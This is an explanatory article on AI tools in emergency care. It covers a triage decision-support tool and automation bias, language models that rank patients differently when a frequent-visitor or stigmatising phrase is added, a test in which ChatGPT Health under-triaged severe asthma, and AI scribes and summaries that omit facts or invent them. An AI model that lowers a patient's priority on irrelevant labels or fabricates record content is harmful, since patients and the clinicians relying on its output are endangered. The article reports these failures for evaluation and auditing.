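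Recognition of patients who needed emergency surgery did not improve. The tool's inputs may contain too little information about these patients. Someone with appendicitis can have normal vital signs and a common complaint, and the tool has no input for what a nurse feels when pressing on the abdomen. Chest pain also became more common among low-acuity patients, and shortness of breath among high-acuity ones. Most chest pain is harmless, so its shift toward low acuity may be good sorting. But a tear in the aorta can also begin as chest pain and may need an operation within hours, so a department looking for mistakes should start with chest pain patients at level 4.

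Patients also reached their first care area sooner, and the median stay fell by 19 minutes. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attribute 15.6 of those minutes to the tool. For patients transferred to critical care, the wait beforehand fell by more than two hours.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the tool caused all these changes. Two consecutive half-years always fall in different seasons, and the study period included several waves of Covid. Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company, funded the study. Its parent company, Danaher, also owns Radiometer, which sells the tool. Jeremiah Hinson, who worked on both studies, works for Danaher and is entitled to royalties. An independent group should repeat the study, although none of this means its numbers are wrong.

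### How nurses do without a tool

The rise in low-acuity assignments from 24% to 35% is less alarming given that unaided nurses underuse those levels. In the Californian data, Sax and colleagues found that nurses gave level 4 or 5 to only half of the patients who turned out to need fewer than two resources and no critical treatment. Most of the others were placed in level 3, which accounted for 61% of all visits. According to ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023), departments see high-acuity patients within minutes and often send low-acuity ones to a separate stream for quick treatment, while patients at level 3 wait longest. Correctly moving patients out of level 3 should therefore shorten the wait for them and for those behind them.

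In unaided triage, the rate of under-triage also varied threefold among the 21 Californian departments. Patients taking insulin or tablets that lower blood sugar accounted for 10.0% of all visits but 14.1% of under-triaged visits, and Black patients accounted for 15.1% of all visits but 18.2% of under-triaged visits. One likely cause of such errors is the nurse's first impression. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*, a comparison of GPT-4 with medical experts, notes that nurses may be biased towards a less urgent level when a patient initially seems stable.

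Sax and colleagues judged each triage level by rules that eight clinicians had agreed on. When pairs of those clinicians reviewed 200 records by hand, their judgments matched the rules in 96% of cases. The exceptions involved pain, long specialist consultations and social problems, which the rules couldn't easily capture. Nurses do take these factors into account, so some of their apparent errors will reflect them.

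The sensitivity of 65.9% for critically ill patients in California can't be compared directly with the 78.8% at the Yale departments before they began using the tool, because Sax and colleagues counted patients who received certain urgent treatments, while Taylor and colleagues counted deaths and intensive care admissions.

### Why frequent agreement does not show that agreeing is safe

Taylor and colleagues also sorted nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses who often agreed generally did better than the tool alone, and those who seldom agreed always did worse than it. These results don't show that nurses should agree more often, though a manager could easily draw that conclusion.

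Suppose triage has only two levels, urgent and not urgent, and the tool is right for 80% of patients. One nurse is right for 90% and another for 60%, and neither sees the tool's suggestions. If their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, the better nurse will agree with it for 74% of patients (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong), and the weaker nurse for 56%. As in the study, the nurse with the higher agreement rate is more accurate than the tool and the other nurse is less accurate, even though the tool has influenced neither of them. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a passage that *What if AI ran ER triage?* quotes, saying that the high-agreement nurses may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the tool).

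The result shows that the high-agreement nurses weren't copying every suggestion. A nurse who did that would score exactly as well as the tool, so anyone who scored higher must have overridden some suggestions, and usually with good reason. But a nurse's average score doesn't show how she responds when the tool is wrong. Suppose the tool gives wrong suggestions for 200 of 1,000 patients. A nurse who accepts all 800 correct suggestions and corrects 50 of the wrong ones agrees with the tool 95% of the time and is right for 85% of patients, which is better than the tool. She has also accepted 150 wrong levels. If she would have been right about 120 of those 200 patients on her own, she made 70 fewer correct decisions about them because of the suggestions, however much the tool helped with other patients. This loss is automation bias, and it can't be measured from an agreement rate.

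To tell good judgement from deference, researchers need to know which level the nurse would have chosen before she saw the tool's suggestion. She would record a level, see the tool's level and then record a final one. Two clinicians who had seen none of these levels could later decide the correct one from the chart. The informative patients are those for whom the nurse's first level differed from the tool's.

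| Nurse's first level | Tool's level | Nurse's final level | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | She resisted a bad suggestion |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She deferred, and the patient lost by it |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The tool corrected her |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She rejected a good suggestion |

If cases in the second row are rare and those in the third are common, following the tool is mostly safe. Recording a first level may make nurses more careful, so a stricter trial would also hide the tool's suggestion on randomly chosen shifts and compare how nurses did with and without it on patients for whom the tool was wrong. An extra entry for every patient would be a lot of work for a busy triage desk, but a department could do it for a few weeks.

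### Admissions from the low-acuity queue

Hospitals can look for patients who were triaged as less urgent than they were by counting admissions among those assigned level 4 or 5. These patients should rarely need a hospital bed, so an admission is a reason to check the chart. Taylor and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of low-acuity patients were admitted, both before and after the departments started using the tool, which is somewhat reassuring.

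The admission rate among low-acuity patients shows, at least, that nurses weren't moving patients down at random. With the tool, they evidently picked out patients at lower risk. Had the low-acuity share stayed at 23.9%, the busier second period would have had about 21,800 low-acuity visits, so about 10,500 more patients than expected got a low level. At the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, 16.0% of level 3 patients were admitted. If the Yale departments had a similar rate and the extra patients had been typical of level 3, they alone would have pushed the admission rate among low-acuity patients above 5%.

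The number of low-acuity patients admitted can grow even if the admission rate stays the same. Four per cent of 19,934 visits is about 800 patients, and 4% of 32,300 is about 1,290. These are upper bounds, since the true rates were below 4%, but at any steady rate the number rises by 62%. A manager who tracks only the percentage would miss this increase, while staff who treat low-acuity patients would see many more who turn out to need admission.

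A small rise in the overall admission rate can also hide a larger difference between the original visits and the added ones. If the rate had risen from 3.0% to 3.5%, admissions would have increased from about 600 to 1,130. The 12,366 added visits would then have had a 4.3% admission rate, about 43% higher than the original group's.

A patient may be triaged reasonably and still be admitted, either because they get worse later or because they can't manage at home with a minor injury. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?*, a study of ten prediction models, notes that the Emergency Severity Index exists mainly to prioritise care, not to predict who will be admitted. Sax and colleagues, by contrast, counted every admission from level 4 or 5 as under-triage. That makes sense for 5 million visits, which are too many to review individually,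 but it is too harsh a way to judge an individual nurse.

Counting admissions also favours this tool, because its lower levels are based on the predicted chance of admission. Few admissions at levels 4 and 5 show that the prediction works as its designers intended, but not that each patient was in the right place. A wrong level 4 can be dangerous even without a longer wait. Low-acuity patients are often treated faster than those at level 3, but they may be seated in an area without beds, where staff expect sprains and sore throats.

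A useful audit would therefore report both the number and the rate of low-acuity admissions, and include a review of those patients' charts. For each patient, the reviewer needs the triage levels given by the tool and the nurse, how long the patient waited to see a doctor, and whether the patient went to intensive care. The audit will miss patients sent home by mistake unless the hospital also looks for those who came back. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the department.

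Whoever runs the audit shouldn't also be responsible for patient throughput, because the hospital earns more when patients move faster, and low triage levels help them do so. The three departments handled 7,795 more visits without extra staff or space. Levin and colleagues estimate that this added $12.6 million to the hospitals' operating margin, assuming that 80% of costs stay the same when more patients come. If every visit costs the same amount, the gain is $0.9 million.

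### Trials and forecasts elsewhere

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), a study from Istanbul, appears to offer much stronger evidence. The study assigned 18,000 adults in equal numbers to the American Emergency Severity Index, the Manchester Triage System (a European scale based on symptom flowcharts) or Infermedica, a commercial program that asks about symptoms and suggests an urgency category. Patients waited an average of 15 minutes for a doctor with Infermedica, 25 with the Emergency Severity Index and 35 with the Manchester system. Complications affected 4.4% of patients with Infermedica, 7.2% with the Emergency Severity Index and 10.3% with the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system.

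These effects would be very large for a change in triage method, and there are good reasons not to believe them yet. The study ran for 23 days at one hospital and excluded unstable patients, whom triage most needs to find. The paper describes the study as both randomised and observational. A common set of clinical criteria put 9.9% of the Infermedica patients in the worst risk group but 20.0% of the Manchester patients, a gap that would almost never occur if 6,000 people had been randomly allocated to each group. Either the groups differed from the start or the triage method affected the risk rating, and either problem would make the comparison of deaths unreliable.

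The error rates are no more reliable. Reviewers checked 300 charts per group, yet the paper reports errors as counts out of 6,000, and its 0.93% error rate for Infermedica would amount to fewer than three of the charts checked. Satisfaction scores ranged from 8 to 10 in the Infermedica group, 7 to 9 in the American group and 6 to 8 in the Manchester group, which is unusually regular for 12,800 survey answers. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended. Boğa himself warns against drawing causal conclusions, and the study isn't a sound basis for choosing a hospital's triage tool.

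Reviews of AI triage find that the tools predict well, but they find little evidence about how the tools affect patients. In four studies that Ashour and El-Banna examined, the AUC of AI-assisted triage was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage. The AUCs they pooled varied widely between studies, and they calculate that a new study's AUC could plausibly fall between 0.80 and 0.92. They conclude that such figures don't establish that patients have better outcomes. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, found only six studies of clinical impact. None were American, and the largest had 22,272 patients. The Taylor study has weaknesses, but it is unusually informative about what happens when nurses use such a tool.

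Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, asked 574 triage nurses at six Mount Sinai hospitals to predict, yes or no, whether each patient would be admitted. They compared the answers with a model's forecasts for the same 46,912 visits.

| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 52.2% | 60.6% |
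| Accuracy (share of all forecasts that were right) | 81.6% | 85.4% |

The model was slightly more accurate than the nurses at predicting admissions. Only about a fifth of these patients were admitted, so predicting that every patient would go home would have been right about 80% of the time, nearly as often as the nurses were. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) overstates the result, because the researchers did not test the model in live use or measure anyone's workload.

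When the researchers combined the nurses' answers with the model's, accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 86.7% for the model alone at the same threshold. This doesn't show that nurses have nothing to add. The triage level that the nurse had assigned was among the model's strongest inputs, so the forecast already reflected much of her judgement. The researchers also combined the answers by a simple vote, which gives a nurse who is certain no more weight than one who is guessing. The inputs that Levin and colleagues list for the Yale tool don't include the nurse's level, so a disagreement between that tool and a nurse is closer to a second opinion.

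### What could alert a nurse to a wrong level

At triage, the nurse doesn't yet know whether the patient will be admitted. Her best evidence against a suggestion is whatever the tool wasn't given. For the 70-year-old woman, that might be grey, sweaty skin, or the daughter's remark that her mother was doing the crossword yesterday and today can't say what month it is. If the tool suggests level 3 and the nurse first thought level 2, it is worth taking ten seconds to read the displayed reasons. She can easily reject a reason based on a mistyped pulse, or a list of reasons that leaves out what worried her.

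The listed inputs also leave out medicines and blood sugar, although the tool may have "diabetes" among the patient's medical problems. Low blood sugar caused many of the under-triaged visits in California, and the confusion it produces can look like confusion from any other cause. A finger-prick test takes about a minute and doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of risk.

When the tool suggests a more urgent level than the nurse expected, she should look again, because her impression that the patient is stable may be wrong. Nurses at the Yale departments recognised critically ill patients more often with the tool than without it. When the tool suggests a less urgent level, she needs a specific fact about the patient before she accepts it. This applies especially to chest or abdominal pain, since the tool did not help nurses recognise patients who needed emergency surgery.

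If the nurse chooses level 3 and the tool suggests the same, no disagreement signals a possible error. The suggestion is based on measurements taken when the woman arrived, which can be out of date after an hour in the waiting room. Taking her vital signs again may then reveal the error. Her daughter may also alert staff, provided somebody has told her to come straight back to the desk if her mother gets drowsier.

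## Language models that rank patients: errors set off by a single detail

The tool at the Yale departments uses a fixed list of measurements, complaints and diagnoses, while a large language model can read anything staff have typed into the record. That helps if the triage note includes the daughter's remark about the crossword. But the record may also include "17 visits in the past 12 months", which has little to do with how ill the woman is tonight but can still affect where the model ranks her.

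### Two equally ill patients and one added phrase

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center measured this effect in a 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine. They used real emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later got worse. They asked three open-source language models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and which one staff should see first. The records showed what happened next, so every question had a right answer that didn't depend on a clinician's opinion. With neutral clinical information, all three models picked the right patient well above chance, according to UT Southwestern's announcement, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026).

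The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who later deteriorated, and asked the models again. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail. A frequent-visitor label turned the model's choice away from the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label worsened every model's choices to some extent at both hospitals. Neither account names the three models, so a hospital can't tell from either one whether its own model is affected.

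The researchers added the label themselves, so it gave no information about what happened to the patient. In ordinary practice it might give some, because people who come every week may well be less likely to need intensive care on any one visit. A model that has learned this pattern would often be right, but it would still fail a frequent visitor who is having a heart attack.

In Jarrett's study, stigmatising phrases, which convey disapproval of a patient or doubt about what she reports, did more damage than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* gives "drug addict", "non-compliant" and "poor historian" as examples, and points out that staff can copy such terms from one note into the next, so that a single irritated remark may stay in a patient's record for years. AI-written notes could repeat these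 terms in the same way.

Tone may not explain all of that gap. One neutral phrase was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", and its stigmatising counterpart, "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", describes a different medical situation. But somebody who injected heroin today is at greater risk of an overdose or a bloodstream infection than somebody on stable treatment, so a model that lowers the patient's priority in response to the second phrase is changing it in the wrong direction.

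Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift, but this may not hold elsewhere. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, found biases that depended on the combination of a patient's sex and race, which a test that adds one detail at a time could miss. Alexander also reports that Jarrett's results varied a lot by model, so a single model could still have shifted in a harmful way.

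Nurses and doctors have similar biases. UT Southwestern compares the result to the way staff treat patients they call "frequent flyers". *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a figure that Black men are 41% more likely than white women to be under-triaged in existing practice. Neither account of Jarrett's study gives a figure for nurses on the same pairs, so it is unclear whether the models do worse than the staff they would advise.

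### Why the error does not show in any single answer

Suppose a model ranks the 70-year-old woman behind a man with a kidney stone, explaining that her blood pressure is normal, she has no fever and he is in severe pain. All of this is true, and a sensible colleague might have ranked them the same way. The nurse may dislike the frequent-visitor label in the woman's record, but she can't tell whether it changed the ranking, because nobody has run the model without it.

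Experience with the tool won't help the nurse much either, because even in the worst case in Jarrett's study, the label caused a harmful reversal in only about one comparison in ten. If she has watched the tool rank several frequent visitors sensibly, she has good reason to trust it with the next one.

Other details, including the first one in the note, can have the same effect. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on triage conversations in which information arrived step by step, and found that they relied too heavily on the patient's opening statement, an error known as anchoring. If the woman's visit begins with "weakness" and her confusion comes up later, a model may give the confusion too little weight.

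The patient's tone may also trigger errors. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave physicians and five models written cases in several wordings. Most cases came from outside emergency care, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. On the original wording, GPT-4o was right in 91.7% of decisions and the physicians in 90.5%, with the physicians' majority view taken as the correct answer. When the description became more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

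The paper also separately analyzes the cases where rewording didn't change the physicians' majority recommendation. In these cases, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on average, while physicians gained 0.8. This shows that GPT-4o often changed its advice even when the new wording didn't change what most doctors recommended. The comparison can't show that doctors are steadier, because the researchers chose only cases where the doctors' majority held steady.

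If the software lets a nurse edit the text, she can delete the label and ask again. If the answer changes, she has good reason to disregard the ranking and go and look at the patient. The change doesn't prove bias, since some models give different answers even when the text stays the same.

### A paired test on a department's own records

Before a model affects anyone's care, a department can test it systematically on past patients' records by changing a single fact and comparing the model's answers. Researchers call this counterfactual testing. Published scores are a poor substitute. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* that most evaluations rely on simulated scenarios or curated datasets.

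The following version adapts Jarrett's design and adds some controls.

1. Find past patients who died or went to intensive care soon after arrival. Pair each with a patient of similar age, complaint, vital signs and triage level who did not deteriorate.
2. Cut both records down to what staff had written by the end of triage. Later notes would give away the answer, as doctors' orders did for the sepsis model. Remove any loaded labels.
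3. Ask the model whom to see first, using the exact software version and prompt (the standing instructions) that the department plans to use. Then swap the order of the two patients and ask again, in case the order matters.
4. Repeat the identical question several times. Any changes are noise, and the effect of a label has to be larger than that.
5. Add one phrase to the record of the patient who deteriorated, change nothing else, and ask again. In a separate copy, add a harmless phrase of similar length instead.
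6. Count how often each phrase turned a right choice into a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse.
7. Ask two clinicians who haven't seen the results whether the phrase should have affected urgency at all.

Suppose the department has 400 pairs of patients, and the model picks the right patient in 300 of them. When staff add "17 visits in the past 12 months", 36 right choices become wrong and 8 wrong ones become right, a net loss of 28. When they add the harmless phrase instead, 15 right choices become wrong and 9 wrong ones become right, a net loss of 6. The visit count itself therefore accounts for a net loss of about 22 correct choices, or 5.5% of the pairs. With only 40 pairs, the same effect would be a loss of about two correct choices, which could easily be chance.

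A tool that assigns triage levels can be tested on one patient at a time, by comparing the level it gives with and without a given phrase. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, did this with ten models and 352 children's emergency visits. They first ran every case five times. MedGemma-4B-PT gave the same level all five times for only 3.7% of the children, so they dropped it from the rest of the study, where its random variation would have looked like bias.

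The table shows how often one of the other models, Qwen2.5-7B, changed a child's level after the researchers added a single phrase.

| Added phrase | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Several recent emergency visits | 19.3% | 6.0% |
| No recent emergency visits | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Active substance-use disorder | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| No substance use | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and admission | 1.7% | 14.2% |
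| No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% |

In the first row, describing the patient as a frequent visitor lowered urgency about as often as the opposite phrase did, so the model was probably reacting to the presence of an extra line. By contrast, mentioning substance use lowered urgency about nine percentage points more often than its counterpart. A psychiatric history mostly made this model more cautious, whereas Jarrett's team found the reverse in theirs. A hospital therefore can't assume that results from one model or age group apply to another.

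Every model's prompt included an instruction to ignore these details unless they directly changed clinical urgency. Qwen2.5-7B still changed its answer in 16.0% of all tests. Two much larger models did so more often, GPT-OSS-120B in 40.8% and MedGemma-27B-IT, which has medical training, in 41.2%. Neither this kind of instruction nor a larger model can be relied on to prevent these errors.

The most consistent model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained further on triage cases, changed its answer in 5.3% of tests. However, it learned from levels that nurses had assigned, so it may have learned their habits as well as their skill. The test also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that assigned level 3 to every child would get a perfect score. Jarrett's design is better in this respect because it also checks the answers against what happened to the patients.

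Bias is easier to detect in a model than in a nurse, provided someone tests for it. A hospital can give a model the same case hundreds of times with one phrase changed, whereas a nurse would remember the case the second time.

### The ChatGPT Health test and the dispute over its format

The best-known test of a language model's triage advice examined ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI service that members of the public use outside the hospital to decide whether they need care. In January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether a remark played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, which produced 960 responses. The study log lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini in thinking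 mode.

*Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*, in Becker's Hospital Review, led with the finding that the tool under-triaged more than half of the emergencies (52%, or 33 of 64 responses). All 64 responses concerned just two conditions. A supplementary set covered four classic emergencies.

| Emergency | Responses that under-triaged it |
|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
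| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic tear together | 0 of 128 |

Over all six conditions, the rate is 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often the tool fails its users, because six conditions can't represent every emergency. The asthma result is still alarming. In the version with measurements, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and the carbon dioxide in the patient's blood was rising, a sign that the lungs were starting to fail. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It justified this with accurate observations, for example that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

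In the test, a single remark playing down the symptoms also affected the advice. In borderline cases, where two adjacent levels of urgency were both acceptable, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when the case included the remark and in 3.3% when it did not. Race and sex had no statistically significant effect.

The test format may have raised the failure rate. The prompt required one letter from A to D, even if the tool would normally ask a question first, and a real user could have answered follow-up questions. No option lay between "See a doctor within 24-48 hours" and "Go to the ER now", so there was no letter for advice to see a doctor the same day. But the format doesn't explain why the tool gave reassurance about an asthma attack this severe. It had up to 150 words to explain each answer, and it missed none of the four classic emergencies in the same format.

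Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, offer a different defence in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026). They argue that a triage decision combines an estimate of risk with a judgement about which mistake is worse, and that nobody had told the model how to weigh the mistakes. If a missed emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer every patient whose chance of an emergency exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + R). That threshold is 9% when R is 10 and 50% when R is 1. The model would send a woman with a 15% chance of sepsis to hospital at the first threshold and keep her at home at the second, although its estimate of her risk is the same.

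Yamin and colleagues asked several models for the probability of an emergency and, separately, for a decision. All ranked the cases well by risk, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. With no priority stated, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies but also referred 12% to 28% of the other cases. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and referred about 10% of the other cases. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse than an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

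This is good evidence that instructions matter. A hospital that uses a language model for triage should state its priorities in the prompt and check that the model follows them, because GPT-5-mini without reasoning barely responded to its instructions. The argument is weaker as a defence of ChatGPT Health. The researchers couldn't reproduce the commercial product, and they concede that it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's risk estimates would allow at the same rate of false alarms. Their main comparison also uses the same two emergencies, so the 94% to 100% is no more general than the 52%.

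In cases that patients could safely have monitored at home, ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses, so a bias against sending people to hospital also doesn't explain all of its behaviour. It seems to have selected the middle options too often, which causes errors at both ends of the scale. Yamin and colleagues reduced the four options to two, emergency department or not, so their analysis doesn't show this pattern.

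### Naming a disease and ranking a queue

Language models can still reason well about emergency patients. In a 2026 study in Science, OpenAI's o1 gave the right diagnosis, or one close to it, at triage in 67% of 76 real cases from a Boston hospital, compared with 50% and 55% for two physicians. With more information, o1 reached 82%, as Black Enterprise's *Emergency Room Study Reveals AI Outperformed Doctors* reports. Its lead over the better physician at triage was only about nine patients, but that is impressive for a model from 2024. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the head of a medical AI company thinks doctors who don't use such models for second opinions are already close to malpractice. He has a commercial interest in that view, but the case for a second opinion is serious.

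Ranking patients takes more than a good diagnosis, though. Suppose the woman with diabetes has a 60% chance of a simple urinary infection and a 15% chance of sepsis. A model that answers "urinary infection" will usually be right and score well. The triage nurse has to decide whether the 15% chance of sepsis puts her ahead of the man with the kidney stone, whose diagnosis is almost certain. That depends on how dangerous each condition is, how quickly it gets worse and who else is waiting.

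ChatGPT Health can identify diabetic ketoacidosis correctly and still give the wrong advice about how soon the patient needs care. In one response, it described the patient's results as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, that the model in the Science study was not significantly better than the physicians at including the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which matter most at triage. They add that the model read text that clinicians had already put in order. Several of these critics work for a company, Atman Labs, but a randomised study they cite, with 1,298 members of the public, supports the second point. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the relevant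 condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given the full written case, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the problem in conversation. A triage nurse would ask better questions than most of those participants, so the drop in a hospital should be smaller.

Language models can also rank patients well when the difference between them is plain. In a 2024 study that Healthcare Dive describes, a model compared pairs of patients who differed in acuity and picked the more urgent one in 89% of pairs, about as often as a physician did on a subset of them. The model was GPT-4, version gpt-4-0314 according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models may be effective in assessing clinical acuity*. The patients in Jarrett's pairs looked equally ill on arrival, so a stray phrase can more easily determine which one the model ranks first.

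For now, a language model is probably more useful at the triage desk for suggesting what might be wrong than for deciding who waits. A nurse can ask it which dangerous causes of the woman's confusion staff haven't ruled out yet. She can check each suggestion against the patient, which she can't do with a place in the queue.

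## AI-written notes and summaries: what goes missing and what is invented

In the survey by Shy and colleagues, emergency physicians reported using AI for notes more often than for triage. Errors in notes also last longer than triage errors, which mostly affect one patient's care during one visit. A wrong note stays in the record, where other doctors will rely on it and other AI tools will use it as input.

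### From speech to a signed note

An ambient scribe's note goes through transcription, selection, drafting and signature, and different errors enter at each step.

The speech recognition that turns the recording into text is prone to errors in drug names. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the stomach medicine pantoprazole was transcribed as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. Any doctor would notice that, but a swap between two real drugs is more dangerous. Fitzgerald (2026), in *AI Scribe Risk Awareness*, a set of slides for emergency physicians, gives the example of metoprolol, a heart drug, being transcribed as metformin, a diabetes drug. Metformin would look normal in the note of a 70-year-old woman with diabetes.

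The software then selects what belongs in the note. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, notes that transcription only has to match what people said, but deciding what can safely be left out takes judgement. Omissions occur at this stage unless the microphone never picked up the fact. In simulated medication histories, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found that adding video reduced omissions, presumably because a camera can capture what is printed on a medicine box when nobody reads it aloud.

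Drafting turns the selected material into clinical prose under the usual headings. Fitzgerald's examples of errors at this stage include symptoms in the wrong order and normal findings that nobody checked, such as "PERRL, EOMI", shorthand for normal pupils and eye movements. Doctors write that phrase so often that a model trained on their notes could easily add it even when nobody has checked the patient's eyes.

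Finally, the doctor edits and signs the note. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues describe how this works at Stanford in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. The draft arrives within minutes of the end of the recording and fills four sections of the note: history, examination, results, and assessment and plan. Another ready-made section records that the clinician reviewed the text, but it can't show how carefully. Any error still in the note when the doctor signs it becomes part of the official record. Experiments on clinicians' checking can measure how many errors remain.

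A summary of an existing record is made from text rather than speech, but it can still leave things out or invent them, and it can also repeat errors in its sources. Only the people who were in the room can check an AI scribe's note against the conversation, unless the hospital keeps the recording or transcript. Anyone with access to the record can check a summary against its sources, if they have time to read them.

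### Summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 100 visits by adults whom the University of California, San Francisco emergency department discharged rather than admitted to hospital. They prompted both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to turn each visit's doctor's note into a discharge summary without adding anything that wasn't in the note. Two emergency medicine residents then compared each summary with the note.

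| Share of summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |
| At least one inaccuracy (contradicts the note) | 10% | 36% |
| At least one fabrication (no basis in the note) | 42% | 64% |
| At least one relevant omission | 47% | 50% |

Fabrications were concentrated in the plan and in the section for other events during the stay. GPT-4 invented outpatient specialist follow-up 11 times and warnings about when to come back seven times. Such warnings are sensible, but the record then shows that the patient was given advice she may never have heard. Omissions were concentrated in the physical examination (20% of GPT-4's summaries) and the history (10%). They included a heart murmur, a cut and concern about a possible paracetamol overdose.

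The study's design inflated the number of fabrications. The researchers used notes from which software had removed identifying details, and GPT-4 filled in the gaps. Filling these gaps led to 15 of its 48 fabrications, including the most dangerous one, a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke" for a patient with migraine. A hospital's own notes don't have these gaps. Without those 15, the share of summaries with a fabrication could be as low as 27%.

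Most errors were minor. On a scale from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), the average was 0.57. Omissions averaged 0.67 and fabrications 0.42. Two omissions could have caused permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had called the stroke team, and another left out the measured pressure inside the patient's eye. A single senior physician gave all the scores, so the difference between the two averages is only weak evidence that omissions are potentially more harmful.

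These figures are out of date, since the GPT-4 version is from June 2023. No one seems to have directly repeated the test with a newer model, but later work suggests that fabrication has decreased more than omission. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark for work on patient records, tested ten recent models and found almost no fabrication. But even with the best prompt, their whole-patient summaries left out 45% to 62% of the clinically relevant findings. Any summary has to leave something out, so that range partly reflects how much the benchmark's designers wanted included.

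*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o at UCSF on a shorter task, writing the single sentence that opens an emergency note. Emergency physicians compared its sentence with the treating doctor's in 99 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o's in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, with 11 ties, and rated GPT-4o's as more accurate (4.18 out of 5 against 3.40). But they judged both sentences only against notes from an earlier hospital stay. GPT-4o had only those notes and the patient's main complaint to work with, while the treating doctor had also met the patient, so a true detail from the bedside could have looked like a mistake.

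### An audit of three commercial scribes

The largest recent count of AI scribe errors is in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so has a commercial interest in concluding that scribes need evaluating. They didn't use Composo's product in the study, and they published their prompts and findings.

In one study, researchers ran 142 consultations through three AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were British primary care appointments with actors as patients, simulated American clinic visits and scenarios the team wrote itself; none came from emergency care. A language model, Claude Opus 5, searched the notes and flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements.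 Only 618 findings survived, and many of those describe the same mistake, so the team estimates that there were about 265 distinct errors.

Of the notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one verified failure. The rate was 21% for one product and 40% and 42% for the other two. The table shows the five largest groups.

| Kind of failure | Findings | Distinct errors (approximate) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
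| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
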